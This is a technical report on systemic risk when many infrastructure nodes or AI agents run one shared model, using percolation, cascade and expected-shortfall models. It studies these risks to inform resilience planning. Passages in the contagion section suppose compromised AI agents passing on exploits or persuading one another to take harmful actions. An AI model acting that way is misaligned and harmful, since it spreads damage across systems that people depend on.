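For rare events, the two effects balance when the event stops about 83% of the nodes. At low levels of damage, each percentage point of independent failures lowers the base case's working share by about 1.15 points. A collapse lowers it by 95.7 points, which is 1.91 points per point of initial damage if the event stops half the nodes, but only 1.06 if the event stops 90%.

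Comparing the formulas over all event probabilities gives the following results for the base case. The average damage is q × g × φ.

| Share of nodes the event stops (g × φ) | Expected loss under joint failure, compared with independent failure |
|---|---|
| Below 38.6% | Higher |
| 38.6% to 57% | Higher while the average damage is below 38.6%, lower once it is above |
| 57% to 83% | Higher for rare events, lower for frequent ones |
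| Above 83% | Lower |

If an event stops 70% of the nodes, joint failure raises the expected loss when the event's probability is below about 46% and lowers it above that. Real shared failures are presumably far rarer, so in practice joint failure would usually raise the expected loss unless one model ran nearly the whole system.

A lower expected loss is not necessarily a reason to prefer joint failure. If 90% of pairs are exposed and the failure rate is 2% a year, an expected 93.8% of the system keeps working under joint failure and 93.6% under independent failure. But joint failure has a 2% chance of losing everything, which independent failure does not. In expected loss, one total collapse counts the same as losing an extra 1% of the system in each of a hundred years. For power and water, most people would consider the collapse worse, because a region can repair a few stations with help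 from the others but has no working stations to help when all of them are down.

### Chance variation in finite networks

Close to the threshold, chance can determine whether a network survives or collapses, even when failures are independent. Havlin and colleagues show cascades where this happened in two coupled random networks with up to 128,000 nodes. In smaller networks, chance matters over a wider range of damage.

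*Controlling the uncertain response of real multiplex networks to random damage*, by Ginestra Bianconi and two colleagues, examines this kind of variation in a combined network of 73 airports served by American Airlines and United Airlines. Each airline's routes form one network, and an airport counts as working only if it belongs to a group of airports that are connected through both. The researchers drew a million random damage patterns at each damage level, with every airport failing independently, and recorded the size of the largest such group.

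At an average damage of about 60%, the distribution of results had two peaks of equal height. At one peak, about 27% of the airports still formed a connected group, and at the other, only a single airport was left. The average over all patterns did not reveal these two peaks because it declined smoothly as damage increased, which made the network look sturdier than it was. The most likely outcome dropped abruptly from 27% to a single airport, which made the network look too fragile, because more than half of the patterns at this point still left a sizeable group.

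The share of airports that fail varies somewhat because the network is so small, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points at 60% damage. Which airports fail also matters a great deal. When the researchers protected only Chicago O'Hare from the initial damage, the lower peak disappeared and most patterns left a group of around 30% of the airports.

The variation fades as networks grow. In artificial two-layer networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes, the range of damage levels at which the distribution of outcomes had two peaks narrowed as size increased. The average and the most likely outcome still differed noticeably in networks of up to several thousand nodes, the size of many real infrastructures. The regions in this report's examples, with 1,000 pairs, are also within that size, so they would show some of this variation near the threshold even without a shared cause.

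Bianconi (2018), in *Large deviation theory of percolation on interdependent multiplex networks*, describes how fast the variation disappears. Large-deviation theory is the branch of probability that deals with outcomes far from the typical one. If R is the size of the working core, its probability in a network of N nodes behaves like

e^(−N·I(R)),

where the rate function I(R) is zero for the typical outcome and positive for others. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand in a network of 100 nodes would, on this scaling, have a probability of around 10^(−30) in a network of 1,000. In an infinite network, practically every damage pattern leaves a core of the same size.

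To calculate the rate function, Bianconi gives extra weight to damage patterns that leave an unusually small or large core, then works out how rare they are. Her predictions agree well with simulations. When the distribution of outcomes has two peaks, though, the method recovers only a smoothed version of the rate function, which doesn't show the dip between the peaks.

All these calculations assume that nodes fail independently. With a common shock, damage patterns come from a mixture of two distributions, one for periods without the shock and one for periods with it. As the network grows, the outcomes within each kind of period converge to a single value, but the two values remain different. The probability of the worse outcome stays at q, the probability of the shock, instead of shrinking exponentially. This can happen even when the average damage is far from the threshold. The airline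 network's outcome was unpredictable at around 60% damage, whereas the faulty update produces two very different outcomes at an average damage of 1%.

The word "correlated" can cause confusion because Bianconi's *Fluctuations in percolation of sparse complex networks* uses it for the similarity between two separate damage patterns, such as those left by two storms. Within each pattern, the nodes still fail independently, whereas one update can stop many nodes at once.

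### A theorem about risk that does not average out

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general result about populations of AI agents built on one model. They adapt methods from bank regulation, where supervisors have long worried about many borrowers defaulting in the same recession.

Their Theorem 2.4 splits the harm done by agent number k into a common part and a part of its own:

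L_k = a_k·M·B + ξ_k.

B is 1 if the shared event happens, which has probability q, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the common harm, and a_k is how strongly the event affects agent k. The theorem sets the average of these weights to 1 in a large population. ξ_k is harm unrelated to the event, and it is independent across agents, with mean h and finite variance.

Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst outcomes. With a tail level τ of 95%, it covers the worst 5% of periods. If the event is no more frequent than that, so that q is at most 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

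h + Mq/(1 − τ)

as the number of agents grows. The ordinary expected harm is only h + Mq. The gap between them is Mqτ/(1 − τ), and it disappears only when q is zero.

The proof relies on the law of large numbers. In a large population, the separate harms ξ_k average out to h, so the average harm per agent is close to h without the event and h + M with it. A small change in harm changes expected shortfall only slightly, so these two values are enough to calculate it. The event occurs in a share q of periods and the tail contains a share 1 − τ, so the event accounts for q/(1 − τ) of the tail. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the standard single-factor model of credit portfolios uses the same argument.

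The paper's numerical example sets M = 1, h = 0.15 and q = 3%. Of the worst 5 periods in 100, three include the event and have a harm of 1.15 each, and two are ordinary periods with a harm of 0.15 each. Their average harm is 0.75, more than four times the expected harm of 0.18. In the simulation, with up to 2,048 agents and 400,000 episodes, this average settled at 0.752.

The close agreement confirms that Nagaraj and Lee did the algebra correctly, but it is not evidence about real AI systems, because the simulation draws its events from the same assumptions as the theorem. Those assumptions are quite mild, however, and the result would be hard to avoid in any population whose members actually share an event of this kind. The sizes of q and M remain in doubt.

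Harm in the theorem adds up across agents, so joint failure changes only the tail of the distribution. If each agent had its own independent event with a probability of 3%, the expected harm would still be 0.18, and the expected shortfall would also fall toward 0.18 as the population grew. Losses in a cascade do not add up this way, so joint failure also changes the expected loss, which can rise or fall.

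Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, is useful for comparing cascades because similar expected losses can hide very different worst cases. With half the pairs exposed and a failure rate of 2%, the average final loss in the worst 5% of years is 5.5% under independent failure and about 42.6% under joint failure, although the expected losses are 5.5% and 6.2%. In the heat-wave example, the expected shortfall is 100% in both cases, so joint failure's advantage comes entirely from the better half of the outcomes.

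A related theorem in the monograph covers irreversible harm and allows for only a share of the agents being exposed to the event. The part of the expected shortfall due to the event is proportional to that share. In the base case, reducing exposure has a much less even effect. The faulty update still causes a total collapse when the exposed share is cut from 90% to 50%, but cutting it further to 38% leaves 37% of the system working.

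Nagaraj and Lee conclude from this second theorem that only prevention or less shared exposure, not monitoring, can lower the risk of irreversible harm. But they assume that monitoring acts after the irreversible step, so their conclusion holds only for systems where it does. An operator who can stop a faulty update halfway through its rollout would reduce φ and therefore the initial damage.

Theorem 2.4 also assumes that agents do not react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee relax this by letting each agent partly imitate the average of its peers. If each agent passes on 60% of the peer average, all harms grow by a factor of 2.5, which raises the expected shortfall in the example from 0.75 to 1.875. A separate theorem covers contagion, where harm spreads from agent to agent along a network.

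The monograph is dated 22 August 2026. Nagaraj and Lee call it preliminary, say the views are their own and not the Federal Reserve's, and disclose that they used generative AI tools in producing and proofreading it. They describe all of its parameters as illustrative and leave largely unsolved how to estimate real values. They note that an organisation may have seen one event that hit all its agents, or none, in its history.

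A short record without failures is easy to misread when copies can fail together. Suppose an operator has run 5,000 copies of a model for 20 years without a failure. If the copies fail independently, the record covers 100,000 copy-years, and the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.003% a year for each copy. If the copies can only fail together, the record covers just 20 years of experience, and at the same level of confidence the probability of a shared failure could be as high as 14% a year.

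## Where the failed nodes sit: comparison with random, hub and localized removal

If a faulty update stops 30% of a region's pairs of stations, the model's prediction from then on depends only on which pairs stopped, because the spreading rule is the same whatever caused a node to fail. If the failed pairs include the busiest stations, or all lie in one district, the predicted loss can be much larger or smaller than if they were scattered at random.

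### Exposed nodes scattered at random

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are chosen by lot to get the AI model, and the update then stops all 300. Every set of 300 pairs is equally likely to be the one that fails. The same is true of independent failures, once we know that exactly 300 pairs have failed.

The surviving networks are therefore statistically identical in the two cases, which is why the percolation equations gave the same result for both. The argument doesn't depend on percolation, so it also holds for models in which failure spreads through overload. It holds when the hit share φ is below 1 too, as long as the exposed pairs fail at random, regardless of position. A shared cause of this kind changes the probability of large starting damage but not the effects of that damage.

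Independent failures hit a new random set of nodes each year, whereas an update that stops every exposed pair hits the same set each time. In a small network, which nodes fail can matter a lot, as Chicago O'Hare did in the airline network. Two regions with equal exposed shares may therefore face quite different losses. An operator who knows where the copies run can simulate the failure of those nodes instead of relying on an average over random sets.

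### When the busiest nodes adopt first

Real operators don't draw lots. They may install AI first at the stations that handle the most traffic, and an event that stops these early adopters resembles a deliberate attack on hubs. Modellers usually represent such an attack by removing nodes one at a time, with a bias towards nodes that have many links. The probability that node i, which has k_i links, goes next is

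W(k_i) = k_i^α / Σ k_j^α,

where the sum runs over all nodes still present. The exponent α sets the strength of the bias. With α = 0, removal is random. With α = 1, a node with eight links is four times as likely to go next as a node with two. As α grows very large, nodes go strictly in order from the most linked down, and a negative α spares the hubs. For AI, α can describe how strongly buyers favour busy nodes.

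*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared a random graph with a scale-free network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In a scale-free network, most nodes have few links but a few hubs have very many. The average shortest path between two nodes in the scale-free network stayed the same when 5% of nodes failed at random, but doubled when the 5% with the most links failed. Removing the most-linked nodes first broke the network into small pieces after about 18% were gone. The same happened after 3% were removed from a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, and after 6.7% were removed from a sample of 325,729 web pages. These maps are more than 25 years old, so the exact percentages may no longer apply.

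Albert and colleagues report that the random graph breaks down when about 28% of its nodes are removed, whether by random failure or by attack. For a mean degree of 4, the standard percolation formulas instead give 75% for random failure and about 36% when the most connected nodes are removed first. The formulas still support the paper's main point that hubs make a network sturdy against random damage but fragile when the hubs themselves fail.

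Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, extended the analysis to two networks that need each other. Their method replaces the attacked network with a substitute, chosen so that random removal from the substitute leaves the same kind of network as the attack leaves in the original. For a random graph and α = 1, the substitute is another random graph, with the mean degree reduced from k to kf², where

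f = 1 + ln(p)/k.

At 30% damage and k = 4, f is about 0.911, so the substitute has a mean degree of 3.32. If the number of links in network A determines which pairs fail, the working share in the base case satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kf²P))(1 − e^(−kP)).

The second bracket is the same as before, because the random pairing means that the failed partners are a random selection from network B.

Solving for the thresholds gives the initial damage at which each system collapses. The last row follows from the same reasoning, but with the most connected nodes removed from network A.

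| Which nodes fail first | Single network, k = 4 | Two interdependent networks, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 75% | 38.6% |
| Probability proportional to number of links (α = 1) | 58.8% | 31.8% |
| Strictly from the most linked down | 36.2% | 21.5% |

With α = 1, an event that stops 30% of the pairs leaves 46.4% of the system working instead of 55.8%. At 10% damage the difference is small, 83.0% against 83.8%. In a random graph, the bias matters mainly for events that are already large. It would matter more in a network with real hubs, which the base case lacks. Huang and colleagues find that interdependent networks are more sensitive to α when the number of links per node varies more widely.

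Keeping the AI model away from the busiest stations protects a single scale-free network extremely well, but it protects coupled networks less. Huang and colleagues considered two coupled scale-free networks with a mean degree of 4, in which damage starts with the least linked nodes of one network and moves on to better linked ones. A single network of this kind has no collapse threshold, but the coupled pair collapses once about 54% of the nodes have failed, because a poorly linked node in one network may be the partner of a hub in the other. A utility that protects its busiest substations would also have to check which pumping stations they rely on.

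*Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks* (2019) reports that when only some nodes depend on a partner, an attack that avoids these dependent nodes can do more damage than one that focuses on them, over a wide range of dependency strengths. This is plausibly because removing a dependent node also removes a route along which failure could have spread later.

### When adoption is clustered

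A regional utility may install one AI model in all its stations, which are mostly neighbours. If the model fails, the damage forms a hole in the network. *Percolation of localized attack on complex networks* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2014) represents this by removing a random node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, until a given share of the nodes has been removed.

On a random graph, this localized removal has exactly the same effect as random removal. Which nodes are removed next depends on the links of nodes already removed, but never on links between two survivors. Each pair of survivors is still linked with the original small probability, so the survivors form a random graph with mean degree pk, as they do after random removal. The base case would therefore still tolerate 38.6% damage if all the failed substations were neighbours on the grid, provided that their partners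 are scattered across the other network.

Shao and colleagues describe this as two effects that cancel out. Damage that spreads along links reaches well-linked nodes sooner, which makes it worse. But only the nodes at the edge of the failed region have links to the survivors, so many of the lost links were between nodes that failed anyway.

The balance tips in other networks. If every node has the same number of links, k₀, and the wiring is otherwise random, there are no well-linked nodes to reach, so only the second effect remains. The critical threshold for such a random regular network is 1/(k₀ − 1) under random removal, but

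p_c = (k₀ − 1)^(−k₀/(k₀ − 2))

under localized removal. With four links per node, the network falls apart after 66.7% random damage but only after 88.9% localized damage. In scale-free networks the result depends on how unequal the nodes are. Where the largest hubs dominate, localized damage is worse than random damage, and where the numbers of links are more even, it is milder. A regular lattice, such as a square street grid, withstands a localized hole of almost any size, because the streets outside the hole remain connected.

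These comparisons may depend on how a node fails. *k-core percolation on complex networks* (Yuan, Dai and colleagues, 2016) uses a stricter rule, under which a node needs a minimum number of working neighbours instead of a single connection to the giant component. A random graph with a mean degree of 10 and a minimum of four neighbours collapses after 48.5% damage, whether random or localized. For the biased attack with α = 1, the paper's formula lowers this to about 42%. Random and localized damage also had equal effects on two interdependent random graphs. In strongly unequal scale-free networks, localized damage was about as harmful as the biased attack, because a hub is only a few steps away from almost any starting point.

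### Clustered damage and overload

Rules based on connectivity leave out overload, which is how blackouts typically spread. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (Kornbluth, Barach and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which traffic between every two nodes takes the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and each node can carry its original load plus a fixed margin. After the initial damage, traffic takes new routes, overloaded nodes fail, and the process repeats until no node exceeds its limit.

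In simulations of random regular networks with 5,000 nodes, five links per node and enough capacity for twice the original load, removing about 23% of the nodes at random brought the whole network down. When the removal started at one node and spread outwards, the network survived losses that would have brought it down if they had been scattered.

The explanation is that random damage spreads load unevenly among the surviving nodes. A node's load after the damage depends mostly on how many of its neighbours are left. With ℓ surviving neighbours, the load is roughly proportional to ℓ(ℓ − 1), so a node that has lost one of five neighbours carries about 40% less than a node that still has all five. Random damage leaves many nodes with missing neighbours, so traffic concentrates on those that have lost none, and these fail first. After localized damage, most surviving nodes still have all their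 neighbours and share the load more evenly. The nodes next to the damaged area have lost neighbours and carry the least load. In another set of simulations, in which localized damage was just large enough to cause a collapse, the nodes farthest from the damaged area failed first.

That pattern arises because nodes in a random regular network have no physical location, so a path that avoids the damaged area can run through any other part of the network. It would surprise a grid operator, who would expect a failed line to overload the lines beside it. Kornbluth and colleagues point out that in networks embedded in space, where links join nearby places, localized damage is more destructive than random damage. Power lines and water pipes mostly join nearby places, so the spatial result is probably the better guide to clustered AI adoption.

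Even in spatial networks, the effect of localized removal depends on how failures spread. A lattice that only has to stay connected is almost immune to it, while a spatial network with limited capacity may be especially vulnerable. Before deciding whether one vendor should supply a whole district, a planner needs to know whether failures there spread by disconnection or by overload.

### Failures that hit both networks

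The position of failures in one network relative to those in the other also matters. In the earlier example of the faulty update, the base case survives losing 30% of each network's stations if the failures fall on the same pairs, but collapses if they are chosen separately in each network.

Many cases lie between these two. Suppose that a share d of the nodes fails in each network, and that a share o of the failed nodes in A have partners that also failed. The share of pairs lost is then

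d(2 − o).

With 1,000 pairs and 300 failures in each network, o is 1 if the failures align completely and about 0.3 if they are chosen separately. If 250 of the failed substations have a failed partner, the region initially loses 35% of its pairs, and 46% of the system keeps working. The system survives only if at least 214 of the 300 have failed partners.

When the two stations in a pair need each other, a rule against running both on the same model could therefore increase the damage. If the model still ran 300 substations and 300 pumping stations, but never both in one pair, o would be zero and a fault would disable 60% of the pairs. The rule would help if either station could do the work of both, because the fault would then disable none of the pairs, compared with 30% under complete alignment.

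Bias towards busy nodes makes unaligned damage worse. For separate random failures, the threshold condition is kp² = 2.4554, which gave the earlier limit of 21.7% in each network. With α = 1 in both, the equations of Huang and colleagues lead to

kp²f² = 2.4554,

although the printed formula has f without the square, apparently a slip. The tolerable damage in each network is then about 17.7%.

### Networks with similar wiring

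So far, the partners of neighbouring substations have been scattered across the water network. In real regions, two towns that share a power line often also share a water main. Parshani, Rozenblat and colleagues (2010), in *Inter-similarity between coupled networks*, call this regularity inter-similarity. They measure it by whether partners have similar numbers of links and by whether a node's neighbours depend on its partner's neighbours.

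Inter-similarity limits a cascade by reducing the new damage that each network passes back to the other. Suppose three towns lose their connection to the main power grid. If towns and pumping stations are paired at random, the three towns' stations may be far apart in the water network, and each may have been the only link to other stations. If the two networks are wired similarly, the three stations sit together at the end of one pipe, so losing them cuts off few others. If the networks are identical, no new damage passes back, and the pair behaves like a single network.

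Parshani and colleagues found in simulations that either kind of similarity made coupled scale-free networks much more robust. They also studied the world's ports and airports, which they matched by location into 992 pairs. Well-connected ports tended to lie near well-connected airports, with a correlation of 0.2, and the system withstood random failure better when paired by location than when paired at random. The dependence between ports and airports is rather weak, though. Parshani and colleagues assume that a port and an airport need each other because both rely on the same city's prosperity, and this acts much more slowly than a power cut on a pump. They also had to assume that a port or airport stops working once it has lost 75% of its traffic, because the networks were otherwise very hard to break up.

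Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Percolation of Interdependent Networks with Inter-similarity*, later solved the problem exactly for random graphs. They call a link common if it joins two nodes in A whose partners in B are also linked. In the port and airport system, 12% of the port links and 18% of the airline links are common. Nodes joined by common links either all survive the cascade or all fail, so Hu and colleagues merge each such cluster into one node. The resulting pair of networks has no common links, so the usual methods apply.

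Their equation can be solved for versions of the base case in which each node still has four links on average, but some of these are common:

| Average number of common links per node | Initial damage at which the system collapses | Share working just before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 (base case) | 38.6% | 31% |
| 1 of 4 | 49% | 15% |
| 2 of 4 | 61% | 5% |
| 4 of 4 (identical networks) | 75% | Declines smoothly to 0 |

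At 40% initial damage, the base case loses all its nodes, while the version with one common link in four keeps about 42%.

The table may also help explain why the two papers disagree. Parshani and colleagues concluded from simulations that highly similar networks decline gradually, whereas Hu and colleagues proved for random graphs that the collapse stays abrupt unless the networks are identical. With two common links in four, the final drop is only about 5% of the nodes, which would be easy to mistake for a gradual decline in a simulation. The two papers studied different networks, so this may not be the whole explanation. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, because most of the system has already stopped before the final drop.

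Coupled networks tolerate more damage when partner nodes have similar numbers of links, even if the networks have no links in common. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich, 2010) gives every node a partner with exactly as many links as itself. This raises the tolerable damage in the base case from 38.6% to about 48.6%, because well-linked nodes no longer depend on poorly linked ones. *Avoiding catastrophic failure in correlated networks of networks* (Reis, Hu and colleagues, 2014) finds that coupled scale-free networks are especially fragile when hubs in one connect to poorly linked nodes in the other. However, that paper tested its theory on brain scans, which don't show how utilities connect their systems.

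These benefits apply to random damage. Matched partners are more sensitive than randomly paired ones to who adopts AI first, because an event biased towards busy pairs removes well-linked nodes from both networks at once. With α = 1, the tolerable damage falls from 48.6% to about 36% for matched partners and from 38.6% to 31.8% for random pairing. Matching still leaves the system better off, but its advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 4.

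## What a cascade adds to a large simultaneous failure

Studies of contagion often start with one failed node, called the seed, to test whether its failure can spread to a sizeable part of the network. This approach suits local accidents, but a shared cause makes many nodes fail at once. Some standard results about which networks are safe and how to contain an outbreak then no longer hold.

### Contagion from a single seed

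One such result is Theorem 2.7 in the monograph by Nagaraj and Lee. It describes a large population of AI agents linked at random. A fault or an attacker compromises one randomly chosen agent, and each link passes the compromise on with the same probability, independently of the others. The branching ratio R is the average number of links per agent times the probability that a link passes the compromise on. With an average of four links per agent and a 20% chance of transmission, R is 0.8.

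If R is below 1, the outbreak soon dies out. At R = 0.8, the seed compromises 0.8 further agents on average, those compromise 0.64 more, and the whole series adds up to 1/(1 − R), or five agents, however large the population is. If R is above 1, the outbreak can reach a fixed share S of all agents, given by

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

This is the equation for the giant component of a random graph in which every node survives, with R in place of the mean degree. The links that would transmit the compromise themselves form a random graph, and a seed in that graph's giant component reaches every other agent in the component.

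For R = 2, the giant component contains a share S of about 0.80 of the nodes. A random seed lands in it with the same probability, so about one outbreak in five dies out early, and the average outbreak size over all seeds is S², or 63%. Nagaraj and Lee use the 80% figure because a designer needs to know how large an outbreak gets when it doesn't die out early.

The theorem also covers a population split into m isolated segments of equal size. A single seed can then reach at most S/m of all agents. In simulations with 4,000 agents and R = 2, the worst outbreak in any one segment reached 0.80 of the whole population when it was undivided, 0.40 with two segments, 0.20 with four, 0.10 with eight and 0.05 with 16.

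### Seeds in every segment

In Remark 2.8, Nagaraj and Lee note that this cap applies to each seed separately. An attacker who starts an outbreak in all 16 segments can cause 16 outbreaks of 5% each, which restores the full 0.80. They describe the cap as valid for unintentional failures that start at a single point. A faulty update is also unintentional, but it starts failures wherever the model is installed. If the update makes agents send corrupted instructions to the agents they work with, and all segments use the same model, the segments offer little protection.

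With one seed per segment, the average loss is 63% rather than 80%, because some of the 16 outbreaks die out early. With three random seeds in each segment, the chance that at least one of them lands in the giant component is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. *Trend-driven information cascades on random networks* (2015) uses the same kind of formula and finds that, as long as the seeds are a tiny share of the network, adding more of them makes a large cascade more likely but not larger. A shared cause that hits even a few percent of a large population puts many seeds into every segment, so nearly every segment has an outbreak.

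The result depends on how the operator creates the segments. The theorem assumes that agents keep as many links as before, all of them now inside their own segment, so R stays at 2. If the operator instead cuts the links between segments, each agent loses most of its contacts, and with 16 segments R falls to 2/16, or 0.125. If a shared cause then stops 30% of the agents, contagion raises the total loss only to about 33%, compared with 88% at R = 2. Most of this protection comes from the lower R, which an operator could also achieve without segments by removing links throughout the network.

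Failures can also cross between segments. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that can persuade each other to take harmful actions as well as pass on technical exploits. If technical links alone give R = 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the combined value is 1.2, and a single seed can reach 31% of the population. An operator who had checked only the technical links would have considered the system safe. Adding the two values assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can also pass on the technical exploit. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the combined value is the larger of the two, 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1.

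### When the shared cause seeds a fixed share

Suppose that a shared cause stops a share g of all nodes and that each failure can then spread. This takes the hit share φ as 1; if it is lower, g × φ replaces g. Let ρ be the share of nodes that have failed by the end. A node still works if it escaped the shared cause, which has probability 1 − g, and if no failed node has passed its failure on. A node receives Rρ failures on average, so, as in the giant-component equation, it receives none with probability e^(−Rρ). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the share still working, 1 − ρ, so

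ρ = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−Rρ).

With g = 0, this becomes the equation for a single seed. When g is above 0, it has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, so in a large network chance no longer decides whether the outbreak grows large. The sharp threshold at R = 1 also disappears. If 10% of nodes fail at the start, the final share of failed nodes is 28% at R = 0.8, 39% at R = 1 and 51% at R = 1.2.

A network with R = 0.8 counts as safe in the single-seed theorem. The equation gives these losses for it:

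| Initial damage | Final loss | Added by contagion, in percentage points | Final loss divided by initial damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 17.2% | 12.2 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 28.1% | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 54.9% | 24.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 71.9% | 21.9 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 84.8% | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The multiplier in the last column starts near 5, the average size of an outbreak from a single failed node. It falls as the initial damage grows, because more of the spreading failures reach nodes that are already down, but the total loss keeps rising. Contagion adds the most percentage points to that loss when the shared cause stops about 30% of the nodes.

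Even an R below 1 can lead to collapse if a physical cascade follows. Suppose that every pair of stations in the base case runs a copy of one AI model, and that an attacker sends some pairs a malicious message, which spreads with R = 0.8 before any physical failure spreads. If the message links are unrelated to the power and water links, the pairs stopped by the message have the same effect as random initial damage. The base case collapses once initial damage reaches 38.6% of pairs, and the attacker can cause that much damage by sending the message directly to only about 16.4% of all pairs.

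At the other extreme, when g and φ are both 1, every node fails at once. The predicted loss is 100% under any spreading rule, because it follows entirely from the assumption that one cause can stop every node. In the base case, the physical cascade adds the remaining 60 percentage points after 40% initial damage, but it can add only 30 after 70%. For very large shared failures, the prediction therefore depends mostly on the evidence for g and φ, and a more detailed network model would improve it very little.

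Nagaraj and Lee derive an equation of the same form in Corollary 2.22, but for the spread of exposure instead of failure. One agent persuades another to adopt a configuration vulnerable to the shared cause, so the exposed share grows before anything fails. At R = 0.8, if an operator gives 5% of agents the vulnerable configuration, 17.2% end up exposed. At R = 1, halving the share the operator configures this way from 1% to 0.5% lowers the exposed share only from 13.5% to 9.7%. Above R = 1, reducing the configured share can't bring the exposed share below S unless the configured share reaches zero. At R = 2, the exposed share stays near 80%. To lower it further, the operator has to limit which agents can contact each other.

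### Nodes that fail only under pressure from several neighbours

So far, a node has had some probability of failing when one neighbour fails. Many nodes can withstand one failed neighbour but not several. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each node a threshold, and the node fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches that threshold. With a threshold of one quarter, a node with four links fails when one neighbour fails, but a node with 12 links fails only when three do.

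Watts called a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour could bring it down. He assumed that the seeds are so few and scattered that no node is next to two of them. Under this assumption, failure can at first spread only through vulnerable nodes, so a small seed can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component. For a random graph and a threshold of one quarter, this condition holds when the mean degree is between about 1.1 and 3.9. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that the network is in pieces below this range, while above it most nodes have too many working neighbours to be brought down.

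When a shared cause seeds a fixed share of the network, many nodes are next to two or more seeds, and Watts's assumption fails. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, worked out the average cascade for seeds of any size. If θ is the probability that a node reached by following a link has failed, their method amounts to solving

θ = g + (1 − g)G(θ),

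where G(θ) is the probability that enough of the node's other neighbours have failed to bring it down. When g is zero and no node fails without a failed neighbour, θ = 0 is always a solution, and nothing need happen. A larger seed raises the right-hand side. Up to a point, the cascade still stops at a small value of θ. Beyond it, that solution no longer exists, and the cascade continues until it reaches the next one, which may be close to 1.

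*A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) simulated cascades on random graphs with 4,500 nodes, a mean degree of 11.5 and a threshold that made nodes with up to four links vulnerable. These settings are far outside the range in which a single seed can start a large cascade, yet about 215 randomly chosen seeds, or 4.8% of the nodes, started one in roughly 20% of runs. The difference between too few seeds and enough was usually no more than about 10% of the seed count.

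For a threshold of one quarter, Gleeson and Cahalane's equation gives a limit of about 4.9%, or 221 nodes, which is close to the simulation result. With slightly fewer seeds, the cascade stops after about 10% of the nodes have failed, but with slightly more, nearly the whole network fails. An operator who had tested such a network by switching off one node at a time would have seen no sign of this danger.

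Gleeson and Cahalane also found abrupt changes where earlier work had found only gradual ones. A page of their paper, reprinted in the University of Vermont's *Complex Networks, CSYS/MATH 303—Assignment 7* (2010), gives an example in which thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. As links are added to a very sparse network, cascades at first grow smoothly unless the mean threshold is above about 0.354. Above that value they appear suddenly, at a mean degree of around 3.1 if the mean threshold is just above it. The bell curve gives some nodes a threshold below zero, so they fail unprompted and act as seeds. At a mean threshold of 0.354, these nodes make up about 3.8% of the network.

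Results for a seeded share can mislead in the other direction when applied to a single seed. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) simulated cascades from 500 different single seeds in networks of a million nodes. In some networks, the cascades came in two sizes, and in one case each size resulted from about 10% of the seeds. The theory for a seeded share predicted only the larger size. A share scattered across the network reaches every part of it, whereas a single seed may start in a part from which failure can't reach the rest.

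### Dividing a loss between the shock and the contagion

After a large failure, investigators may want to know how much of the loss came from the shared cause and how much from contagion. One way to separate the two is to subtract the initial damage from the final loss. With R = 0.8 and 30% initial damage, the final loss is 55%, so the shared cause accounts for 30 percentage points and contagion for 25.

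These 25 points required both the shared cause and contagion. Preventing contagion would have cut the loss by 25 points, to 30%. Preventing the shared cause would have avoided almost all 55 points, because contagion from a single failure would have stopped about five nodes. The two reductions add up to more than the total loss because both include the same 25 points. Anyone dividing the loss between the two causes therefore has to assign those points to one cause, split them by some rule or report them separately.

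Researchers have made such a division for banks, where a recession is the shared cause and contagion begins when one bank's trouble hurts others. In *On the origin of systemic risk*, Montagna, Torri and Covi (2020) modelled euro-area banks using confidential data on €23.2 trillion of exposures, about 96% of the banks' assets. They simulated random defaults among borrowers, followed the losses through the banks and compared versions of the model with different mechanisms switched on. They defined a systemic event as 1.5% of banks defaulting or getting into distress in the same period, which is a quarter in the working paper but a year in a summary with the same title (Covi, Montagna and Torri, 2021).

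The summary lists the following contributions for the end of 2018, in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

| Source | Probability of a systemic event | Average bank's default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks, if independent | 31.2 | 9.9 |
| Correlation between the shocks | 164.0 | 0.0 |
| Fire sales, which push down the price of assets that other banks hold | 83.4 | 0.7 |
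| Losses on loans to other banks, and withdrawn funding | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Interaction between the forms of contagion | 77.0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 358.2 | 14.5 |

Correlation and contagion each contribute about 46% of the probability of a systemic event, with the interaction counted under contagion. The share of systemic risk attributed to economic shocks is 70% in the summary's opening but 54% in its table. The 70% is close to economic shocks' share of the average bank's default probability, which is 68%.

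Correlation between the shocks does not raise the average bank's default probability, but it makes a systemic event much more likely. A supervisor who checked banks one at a time would therefore miss this effect, the largest item in the table. Tests of a single AI instance have the same limitation.

The even split between correlation and contagion is less likely to carry over to AI. It describes one banking system at one date, where an event counts as systemic once 1.5% of banks fail, far less than the initial damage in most of the examples above. The shares could well change if the cut-off were higher or if contagion were added to the calculation before correlation.

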